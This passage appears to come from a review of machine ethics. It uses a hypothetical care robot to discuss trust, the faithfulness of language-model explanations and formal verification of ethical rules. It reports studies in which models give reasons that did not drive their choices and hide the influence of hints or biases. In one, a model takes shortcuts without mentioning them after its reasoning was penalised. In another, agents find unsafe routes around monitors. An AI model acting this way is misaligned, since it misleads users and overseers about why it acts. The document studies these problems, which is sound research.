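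The rival argument is that resemblance helps only when people believe the machine could have the reason it gives. A robot can follow a rule against killing, and a BDI agent can act on a belief about a tablet, but neither has friends to eat with. This would explain the doubts about the cookie story and the limited value of good intentions in a robot that cannot act on them. It could also explain the effect of emotional backstories, because the experimenters had told people those robots had emotional capacities. Esterwood and Robert (2023) similarly suggest in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that some attempts to repair trust after a mistake may work better if people believe robots can feel.

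The second argument fits the findings better, but the most direct evidence for it is a correlation from the cookie study. It also depends on people's beliefs about machines, which can be wrong. For example, a patient may reject the idea that a robot has beliefs, even though its log lists them, and then accept the robot's account of a touching memory that a programmer made up.

An experiment to decide between the arguments should keep the robot's words the same and change only whether the reason is one it could have. The refused dose allows this. Half the participants would learn that the robot has worked on the ward for a year, and half that it started work that morning with no records of earlier patients. After telling the nurse, the robot would give one of three answers:

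- **Personal memory:** "I remember two patients here who skipped this tablet and had seizures. I didn't want that to happen to you."
- **Record:** "My log for this ward lists two patients who skipped this tablet and had seizures. My task is to prevent that."
- **General fact:** "Skipping this tablet can cause seizures. My task is to prevent them."

The year-old robot could have any of these reasons, but the new robot could have only the last. People might trust a new robot less just because it is new, so the researchers would use the groups who hear the general fact to measure that effect. They would measure trust before the refusal and after the answer, then see whether people chose to tell the robot something private. They would ask about plausibility only at the end, to avoid making people suspicious.

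If resemblance to human reasoning increases trust by itself, people should trust the personal memory more than the record, whichever robot gives it. If resemblance helps only when the robot could have the reason it gives, people should trust the memory more than the record when the year-old robot answers, but not when the new one does. People might also have little trust in either answer about past patients from the new robot, but trust both equally well from the older one. In that case, they would care whether the robot could have its reason, but not whether the reason sounded human.

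Repeating the test with a nurse in place of the robot would show whether people are stricter with machines. Like the robot, a nurse on her first day has no memories of patients on that ward, but listeners might assume that she had met them elsewhere. If they give her the benefit of the doubt but not the robot, a reason that doesn't fit the speaker would hurt designers more than nurses.

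## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons produced the decision

Suppose the care robot runs on a language model, and its instructions include a note that the nurse likes to hear about refusals. A patient refuses a tablet that prevents seizures, and the robot tells the nurse. When the patient asks why, it replies, "Because missing this tablet could cause a seizure." The patient finds this convincing, and it is a sound moral reason for telling the nurse. Engineers then rerun the case many times. The robot nearly always keeps the refusal private when they delete the note, but it still tells the nurse when they restore the note and replace the tablet with a vitamin pill. This shows that the robot told the nurse because of the note, not because of the danger it cited.

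The robot's explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the match between the reasons a system states and the process that produced its decision. A BDI agent that builds its explanation from its own log is faithful by design, at least for the steps it logs. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the decision. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, notes that a truly faithful account would require interpreting all of a model's internal activity, which nobody can do, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness. They therefore look for signs of it in what models write and choose.

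### Reasons that do not fit the choice

A stated reason that supports the opposite choice probably did not produce the decision. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Other language models scored the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. At the first stage people try to avoid punishment, at the fourth they uphold rules and social order, and at the fifth and sixth they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

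The scorers put 86% of the models' responses at the two highest stages of moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues say the typical figure for humans is about 20%, with half of people's reasoning at stage four. They suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way. Their most direct evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted stages three and four better. This mismatch between reasons and choices was largest in three mid-sized models and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. In most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed.

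The high scores are weak evidence by themselves. Three scoring models gave similar results, but they were trained in much the same way as the models they scored and may be biased toward the same language about dignity and rights. Kasat and colleagues did not check the scores against human ones. Psychologists dispute Kohlberg's scale, and its top stages describe the kind of language that training rewards. The scale is also better suited to rating reasons than choices, since someone could give a principled argument either for telling a patient the truth or for withholding it.

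Kasat and colleagues also criticize the models because their average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, whereas people's reasoning varies more. But the average stage of a person who applied the same principles to theft, lying and killing would also vary little, and most of us would call that integrity. Two answers can also be scored at the same stage while relying on different considerations.

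A simpler check, which doesn't rely on Kohlberg, is whether a model's explanation contradicts its own choice. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,780 answers to trolley problems and flagged these contradictions by hand. They found them in 8% of explanations under neutral instructions, 5% when they told models to reason as utilitarians, and 14% when they told them to reason as deontologists. In the deontological answers, models often stated a rule against harming innocent people but then chose based on consequences when the stakes were high.

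Some apparent mismatches between stated reasons and decisions may be reasonable. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models deciding about healthcare judge patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour much as people do, but refuse to act on that judgement. A good doctor might do the same on principle. Even a perfect fit between reason and decision would not establish faithfulness, because the danger of a seizure fits the decision to tell the nurse whether or not it produced that decision.

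### Whether models know the right reasons

One reply to the ventriloquism charge is that models have a good grasp of moral considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Strong models' essays had scored only about 60% to 75% against these lists. But when Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write their own lists, the lists captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. The essays scored low partly because 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score from 71 to 89. Language models did much of the matching and rewriting, but the results make it hard to argue that models don't know what matters morally.

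Zhu and Lazar leave open whether models make their judgements for the right reasons. Moral knowledge may make this harder to find out, because a model that can list nearly every consideration for and against telling the nurse can write a sound justification for either choice, regardless of what caused its decision.

Models can also reach the usual human verdict on different stated grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short cases, and leading models matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time. In one case, a person who is asked about paying at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people thought it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong.

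People often disagreed with each other about the grounds too. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the stated grounds as evidence of what caused a verdict. A model might faithfully report unusual reasons, or give very human reasons that had no influence on its verdict.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to connect stated reasons with activity inside the model. In their example, a model asked whether a doctor should break a confidence to prevent harm reasons first from duty, then from character, and finally from costs and benefits. When three models reasoned in four steps, the dominant ethical theory changed at 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps, and fewer than 18% of the answers kept to one theory throughout.

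This could be rationalisation, with the model trying one theory after another until one supports the answer it already favours. But in a related experiment, restricting models to a single theory reduced their accuracy on standard moral questions from 60.8% to 53.4%, so drawing on several theories seems to help. The researchers could also use the internal activity of two models to partly identify which theories a step had used, which counts against the idea that the moral vocabulary is completely meaningless. However, they read this activity after the model had written each step, so they may have detected little more than a record of the words. Huang and colleagues caution that information read from a model may not have affected its decision.

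### Changing the input

To find out what caused a decision, researchers change part of the input and see whether the decision changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention what they changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model classifies whether Jordan acted to help or to take credit. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer from helpfulness to credit. A faithful explanation would cite Jordan's secrecy as a sign of a selfish motive.

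Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted misleading cues in questions, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues swayed the models, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention the cues.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so readers can't take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

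*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90%, which suggests that low rates are not inevitable. Hints that exploited models' tendency to agree with the user were acknowledged 54% of the time, the second-lowest rate. A robot whose instructions mention what the nurse would like may therefore fail to say that this influenced its decision.

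The patient would also see only the robot's answer, not its working. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. He infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it, though answers may omit it because they are shorter. Such figures are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

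*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the reasonable objection to these tests that working can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since every explanation leaves something out. The note about the nurse might have prompted the robot to check what the tablet was for, and the robot might then have decided because of the danger it found. In that case, "because missing this tablet could cause a seizure" would be incomplete but true. The vitamin pill case rules this out, because a robot that acted on the danger would have kept quiet about a harmless refusal. A good test should therefore change the stated reason as well as the suspected cause.

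### When the model has moral preferences

Recent models often ignore planted hints, so hint tests now reveal less. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. The observers were other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

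score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. A model's own explanations also scored about two to four points higher than other models' explanations of the same decisions. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decision-making that an outsider cannot work out from the answer.

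Moral dilemmas produced the lowest score of the seven subjects tested, 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again sparing the women. The principle would probably have persuaded many readers, but it can't account for both choices. One reversal might be chance, because models sometimes answer the same question differently, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

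A model's values can also affect answers that are supposed to be factual. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers set each threshold at the model's usual estimate and varied which side was good, so an unbiased model would have favoured the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

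Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause, whereas the Claude models tended to deny any influence in theirs. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly promised an honest answer while its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model either failed to notice what it was doing or was dishonest about it.

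The bet is artificial, and the comparison between companies isn't entirely fair because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models. Their method detects bias only across many answers, so it cannot show that any particular answer was biased. The patient would face the same difficulty, because engineers could report how often the note about the nurse changes the robot's decision but couldn't be certain that it changed this one.

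A model's written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model could not perform the task well without it. A long calculation is probably one such task. A model may be able to settle a familiar moral dilemma without written reasoning, which could be one reason why its explanations predict so little in such cases.

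Training can make a system's stated reasons less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, if a hospital penalised its robot for writing discreditable reasons, the robot might write more acceptable ones while making the same decisions.

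### People invent reasons too

Defenders of machines can reply that people often don't know why they act either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons.

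Jonathan Haidt made a similar case about morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), arguing that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people mostly reason afterwards, often to persuade others. In one of his examples, people hear about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many condemn it, citing the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, and keep their verdict when reminded that the story rules these out. Their stated reasons don't seem to have produced their verdict. But some of them may not have believed that the pair came to no harm, in which case those reasons mattered more than Haidt supposes.

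This evidence weakens the human standard, because designers who want robots to justify themselves as people do are copying a practice that is often unfaithful. A nurse who says she reported a refusal because of the danger may have been trying to please her manager. Models may do better than people on one narrow point. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of their own choices were often no more accurate than outsiders' guesses, while Mayne and colleagues found that models' accounts of themselves had a small advantage. The methods are too different for a proper comparison, but it would be unfair to reject a robot just because its explanations are sometimes false.

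Nurses' confabulations don't justify excusing the robot's. One nurse's confabulations affect her own patients, but a single model may repeat the same hidden bias in hundreds of hospitals. People can also hold a nurse to the reasons she gives. Once she has said that only danger justifies breaking a confidence, she will find it awkward to report that a patient refused a vitamin pill, so even a reason she invented after one decision can guide her next. A language model may not have access to its earlier explanation unless its designers supply a record, and even then only testing would show whether the record affected its behaviour.

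Machines are also much easier to check than people. Engineers can put a robot through the same situation thousands of times before it meets a patient, changing one detail and erasing its memory of earlier runs, which nobody can do with a nurse. Even if a justification is enough to judge one disclosure, as Babic and colleagues argue, a patient deciding what to tell the robot tomorrow needs these test results. If the hospital had tested the robot with the vitamin pill first, it would have learned that the robot was reporting whatever the nurse liked to hear.

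## Formal verification: what can be proved about an ethical decision

Testing the care robot with a vitamin pill would expose one fault, but only if somebody thought of that test. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. It can reveal faults that no tester would have looked for. Researchers working on ethical robots mostly use model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a model. The method suits written rules best, so the care robot in most of this section has a written policy rather than a language model.

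### Checking the care robot

The model defines every state the robot's reasoning can be in and every step between states. The designers also write a property, a precise statement that should hold throughout. The checker gives the robot one possible set of inputs and follows the run, testing the property in each state. When the run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last input, changes it and continues until it has tried every possibility. Bremner and colleagues describe this as a kind of exhaustive testing. If the property fails anywhere, the checker prints the run that led to the failure, called a counterexample.

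Suppose a patient refuses a tablet. The evidential reasoner may report that missing it is dangerous, report that missing it is safe, or report nothing because the tablet isn't in its data. The robot may or may not be able to reach the nurse. Its policy gives each principle a rank, with a higher number for a principle that is worse to violate:

rank(harm) = 2, rank(privacy) = 1

The robot has two plans. Telling the nurse always violates privacy and is possible only if the robot can reach her. Keeping quiet is always possible, and violates the harm principle if the robot believes that missing the tablet is dangerous. If V stands for the set of principles a plan violates and B for "the robot believes", then:

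V(tell) = {privacy}
V(quiet) = {harm} if B(danger), and otherwise V(quiet) = { }

The designers want the robot to choose a plan only if no available plan is more ethical. With these two plans, that requirement comes down to two properties:

- **Silence property:** □((chosen(quiet) ∧ B(reachable)) → ¬B(danger))
- **Telling property:** □(chosen(tell) → B(danger))

The properties are written in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. The box means "it is always the case that", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Under the silence property, the robot never keeps quiet about a refusal it believes is dangerous when it could reach the nurse, and under the telling property, it tells her only if it believes there is danger.

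Suppose the programmer should have written, "Tell the nurse if you believe that missing the tablet is dangerous," but instead wrote, "Tell the nurse unless you believe that missing the tablet is safe." The table shows what each rule does in all six cases.

| Reasoner's report | Nurse reachable | Intended rule | Mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Tell | Tell |
| Dangerous | No | Quiet | Quiet |
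| Safe | Yes | Quiet | Quiet |
| Safe | No | Quiet | Quiet |
| Nothing | Yes | Quiet | **Tell** |
| Nothing | No | Quiet | Quiet |

The mistaken rule violates the telling property when the reasoner reports nothing and the nurse is reachable. The checker would print that run as a counterexample: the patient refuses, no report arrives, and the robot has no belief that the tablet is safe to miss, so it tells the nurse without believing there is any danger. Tests with a seizure tablet and a vitamin pill would have missed this error if the reasoner had data on both.

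The checker can show only that the rule and the property conflict, so the designers have to decide which one to change. They could correct the rule. If they decide that an unknown tablet is a risk, they should keep the rule and rewrite the property instead.

Both properties hold when the robot stays quiet about a dangerous refusal because it can't reach the nurse. They restrict what the robot chooses and do not guarantee that the patient comes to no harm. They would even hold for a robot that froze after every refusal and never chose anything. To rule that out, the designers need another property, which uses ◇ for "eventually" and ∨ for "or":

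□(B(refused) → ◇(chosen(tell) ∨ chosen(quiet)))

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar problem with rules on consent and the use of financial data. An automatic solver confirmed that the rules were consistent, but the example it found was one in which nobody collected or used any data. The researchers therefore checked separately that the rules excluded each kind of violation and still permitted legitimate data collection.

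### Ethan and the unmanned aircraft

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies model checking to an early version of Ethan, the aircraft system that the care robot's reasoning is modelled on. Ethan's ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. Ethan's planner is called on for labelled alternatives only if the ordinary plans run out or fail.

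One plan can violate several principles. Ethan first compares the worst violation in each plan. If these have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations of that rank, and if the numbers are equal too, it moves down to the next rank. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
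| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Under this method, one graver violation outweighs any number of lesser ones. The field with people is therefore the worst site because of its rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so Ethan lands on the road.

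The researchers ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three options. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same collision risk, breaks a height rule (rank 2) and risks hitting something on the ground (rank 3). The checker explored every possible sequence of the intruder appearing or vanishing and of each plan succeeding or failing. It proved four properties, one for each principle. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

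The four properties establish that if Ethan's chosen plan violates a principle, every other plan it has not yet tried violates something at least as serious. This is weaker than Dennis and colleagues' summary, which says that Ethan does something unethical only if its other options are even less ethical. Suppose turning left had failed and Ethan had then chosen the emergency landing over returning to base. Both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so all four properties would still hold, even though the landing is clearly worse because it involves two more violations. In the scenario Ethan does return to base, and the researchers note that further properties of the same kind could establish that it always picks the most ethical plan.

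Ethan extends Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the checker for Gwendolen examines the same code the agent will run, so there is no separate model that might differ from the program. However, Ethan's designers had to add some beliefs to the program solely for the proof, which they consider undesirable because such additions could affect what the program does.

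*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a short program that uses much the same ranking method. In one example, which is close to the refused dose, keeping a confidence would cause serious harm (priority 90) and disclosing it would violate privacy (priority 40). The program discloses, without anyone having to write an exception to privacy for emergencies. It also has two features that a hospital might want. Designers can make a rule strict, such as a ban on discrimination, and the program then rejects any action that breaks it if another action breaks no strict rule. If two actions violate equally serious principles in equal numbers, the program reports that its principles do not favor either one, so a person can step in.

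### Turning scores into rules

Some ethical machines are not initially in a form that a model checker can handle. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that simulates the results of a robot's possible actions and selects the most ethical one. Their version scored each action with a weighted sum of how near the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot or a human, and how close it brought the robot to the humans. In trials with small robots in place of people, the robot always kept a lone "human" from falling into a hole. When there were two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

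Trials like these show how often the robot succeeds but can't establish that it always picks the most ethical action. Scores also make proof difficult, because a model checker needs a finite number of states and arbitrary numbers can produce infinitely many. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rewrote the engine as a series of filters. The engine adds up the severity of each action's outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters those actions in the same way by their outcomes for the robot. The robot picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal. The new engine rejects an action that is worse for humans however much it benefits the robot, whereas in the original this depended on the weights.

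The researchers first checked the new engine in a simulated world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers settled for the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

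A second check tested the engine without a simulated environment. The checker gave the engine four unspecified actions and tried all 65,536 combinations of their possible outcomes, which were whether a human fell, whether the robot fell, whether a human was in a collision, and whether the robot was. The engine chose an action in which a human fell only when a human would fall under all four actions. This proof is more useful than the first because it does not depend on a crude grid in which the robot can reach any square in one move.

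The rewriting had drawbacks. Unlike weights, the filters can't let a disaster for the robot outweigh a trivial problem for a human, so the robot would let itself be destroyed rather than move slightly too close to someone. The new engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield think this is too simple for many situations, especially in homes where a robot has to balance privacy against reporting, as the care robot does. The proofs also apply only to the rewritten program, not to the one that had controlled the physical robots.

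### Which properties to prove

People disagree about many ethical dilemmas, so designers can't simply prove that a machine does the right thing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, suggest proving two kinds of more limited property. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the option the theory ranks as least unethical. The second is that the program makes the right choice in situations where the right answer is clear, which tests whether the designers chose the right rules.

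In one example, a smart home must evacuate people when there is a fire. It follows the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use energy. At night, people need light to find their way out, so the lights would be a bad effect used as the means to a good one, and the principle forbade the evacuation.

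Each part of this model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. A proof that the program applied the principle correctly would have succeeded. The fault appears only when someone checks whether the home evacuates in every fire, day or night. The system's developers could not agree on how to fix it, although they now lean towards counting the energy as a further consequence of the lights, not the lights themselves as bad.

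Dennis and Fisher also describe a check of this kind from the 2016 journal paper on Ethan. They added an empty field to the possible emergency landing sites and ran the checker on every combination of available sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a road only when no empty field was available.

Proving when the care robot stays silent and when it tells the nurse shows only that it follows its ranking. The hospital should also check clear cases, such as whether the robot always tells the nurse about refused insulin and never about a refused vitamin pill. The vitamin check could well fail, because the ranking ignores degrees of harm.

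### What a proof leaves open

The property about telling the nurse concerns what the robot believes, so it would hold even for the patient who had taken the same tablet an hour earlier. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but add that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". For the care robot, this means a proof that it never tells the nurse without believing there is danger. Nobody could offer the patient that assurance about the language model that reported whatever the nurse liked to hear. However, the proof does not guarantee that the robot's belief is true. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a program that prefers honest advice to manipulation. This preference is of little use if another component mistakes manipulation for honest advice.

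The policy can also be wrong. The 2013 paper on Ethan appears to contain an accidental example, in a scenario where an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed program lists the four ranks in reverse. This is presumably a slip in the paper, because the aircraft reportedly turned left to avoid the collision. A program that used the printed ranks would go straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it followed its policy would still succeed. Verification would reveal the mistake only if it checked a separately written property that used the intended order.

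Even a correct policy may leave out things that matter. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues argue that machines should account for uncertainty, plan over sequences of actions, and allow for conflicting moral theories. Some researchers are trying to verify more complex decisions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which describe processes mathematically, for risk-based ethical decisions. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) applies model checking to actions classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

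The number of states can also grow very quickly. Bremner and colleagues checked whether their robot obeyed its version of Asimov's laws. When the robot had two tasks to choose between, the checker examined 1,192 states and proved each law in less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week.

The trouble arose partly because the checker was including impossible situations. When the researchers tried to prove with it that the robot would eventually choose some task, it quickly found a counterexample in which the comparisons ran in a circle, so that every task was worse than another and none was best. Once they ruled out such circles, the proofs succeeded, but each law took 64 to 77 hours and 1,708,076 states, over 1,400 times as many as with two tasks. A faster computer would help, but each further task would multiply the combinations again. The proofs also depend on the assumption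 that circles never occur. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a monitor on the working robot could detect when such an assumption fails.

### Learned components

Verification is harder when the machine has learned part of its behaviour from data. It is still feasible if the machine has learned explicit rules, like the principle GenEth learned from ethicists. But *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees about neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or need a great deal of computation. Some networks have a "shield" layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. The care robot's designers could use one to stop the evidential reasoner from reporting danger for any tablet on a list of harmless ones. A shield would not help with a tablet that is dangerous to miss only on some days.

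Researchers can also verify properties of a learned system's overall behaviour. Drechsler and Plump describe work by Priya and Rao (2025), who used automated theorem proving to check fairness and other ethical properties of a loan-prediction system and of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Drechsler and Plump consider verifying the internal workings of language models unrealistic with current techniques. They recommend verifying what surrounds the model, such as the tools it can use and the decisions that matter most for safety. For instance, a hospital could let the model talk to patients but have a small, verified program decide whether to send a message to the nurse.

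The evidence so far suggests that guarding single actions is not enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language models that carry out tasks and found no system with a formal guarantee covering a whole task. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, a care robot that cannot message the nurse might write the refusal in the ward notes, where she will read it.

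Somebody also has to translate the hospital's policy into logic. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak, and newer models may well translate better. But a mistranslation can be hard to spot. "Tell the nurse if the refusal is dangerous" and "tell the nurse only if the refusal is dangerous" differ by one word, but the second allows a robot to never tell the nurse anything.

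## The conflict between explanations for users and specifications for proof

Verifiers prove a formula about the care robot, but a patient who asks why it told the nurse hears a sentence. Ideally, the formula and the sentence would mean the same thing. The following argument suggests that they usually don't:

1. A proof needs terms with one fixed meaning and a statement of every condition that affects the result.
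2. An explanation that people accept uses everyday moral words and leaves most of the conditions out.
3. The text that people accept is therefore different from the text that verifiers have proved.
4. If acceptance and proof both matter, somebody must also check the link between the two texts.

Explanations and specifications conflict most obviously over vocabulary and missing conditions. Designers may also have to choose between a decision method that is easy to verify and one that is easy to explain, and manufacturers may prefer explanations that please people to ones that inform them.

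### A threshold the patient never hears about

Suppose the robot's evidential reasoner estimates the risk of harm from each missed dose and records "harm" only if the estimate reaches 5%. The designers had to draw a line somewhere, since missing almost any medicine carries some risk. If r is the estimated risk and ↔ means "exactly when", then whenever the robot can reach the nurse:

chosen(tell) ↔ r ≥ 0.05

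A patient refuses a tablet, and the reasoner estimates a 6% chance that missing it will cause harm. The robot tells the nurse and explains to the patient, "I told the nurse because missing the dose could harm you." The explanation is true, and the patient accepts it. The table shows how well the same explanation would fit other tablets.

| Estimated risk | "Harm" recorded | Robot's choice | "Missing the dose could harm you" |
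|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Tell | True |
| 5% | Yes | Tell | True |
| 4.9% | No | Quiet | True |
| 0% | No | Quiet | False |

A week later, the patient refuses a different tablet, with an estimated risk of 4.9%. Missing this one could also harm the patient, so the patient expects the nurse to come, but the robot stays silent. The proof is still valid and the first explanation is still true. A satisfaction survey after the first refusal would not have revealed this problem.

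A prediction test might have revealed the care robot's problem. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested in two phases whether people and language models predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing its explanations than before. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, like their own. An average improvement could still hide the care robot's problem, because most refusals would fall well above or well below 5%. The testers would need to include tablets close to 5%.

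The 5% figure is invented, but real systems have similar cut-offs. In Dennis and Fisher's illustration of how GenEth compares two actions, "significantly worse" for privacy means a difference in score of more than 2. A patient told only that an action was "significantly worse" could not work out the cut-off.

### Everyday words and fixed terms

According to Charisi and colleagues, engineers can give a machine a general moral term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. For the care robot, harm means a medical risk of at least 5%, but the patient may also count the tablet's side effects or the embarrassment of a lecture from the nurse. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, find the same difficulty in professional codes of conduct. Words such as "confidentiality" and "honesty" can change meaning with the context, and experts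 can hardly write a detailed rule for every situation.

The formula can mislead people too. Dennis and Fisher recommend separating a machine's ethical reasoning from its evidential reasoners, so that engineers can verify the ethical reasoning on its own. With that design, the model checker proves that the robot tells the nurse only if "harm" is on record, but it treats "harm" as a symbol with no meaning. The proof would still succeed if the threshold were 50%. An inspector who saw the word in the formula could make the same mistake as the patient.

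Training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists who had learned a specification language. When a formula referred to real-world things, they tended to fall back on everyday reasoning about those things. People also have trouble writing formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates driving scenarios from a safety standard into logic. The team used a tool that generates examples of what a formula means, which often show that the formula differs from what its writer intended. They had designed the tool for beginners but found it useful themselves, despite their backgrounds in logic.

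Still, differences in vocabulary are probably the easiest of these conflicts to settle, because designers can define their terms. The robot could say, "I tell the nurse when I estimate at least a one-in-twenty risk of harm." This is only slightly longer than the original explanation, and if the patient also knew the estimate, they could have predicted the robot's silence about the second tablet.

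### Leaving things out without saying anything false

Charisi and colleagues take a harsher view of short explanations. They argue that once a system is complex enough, any explanation simple enough for people to follow must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". They have in mind learned systems that may weigh a million features of a case separately, when a readable explanation can mention only the most important few. They compare giving such an explanation to telling children that babies come from the store.

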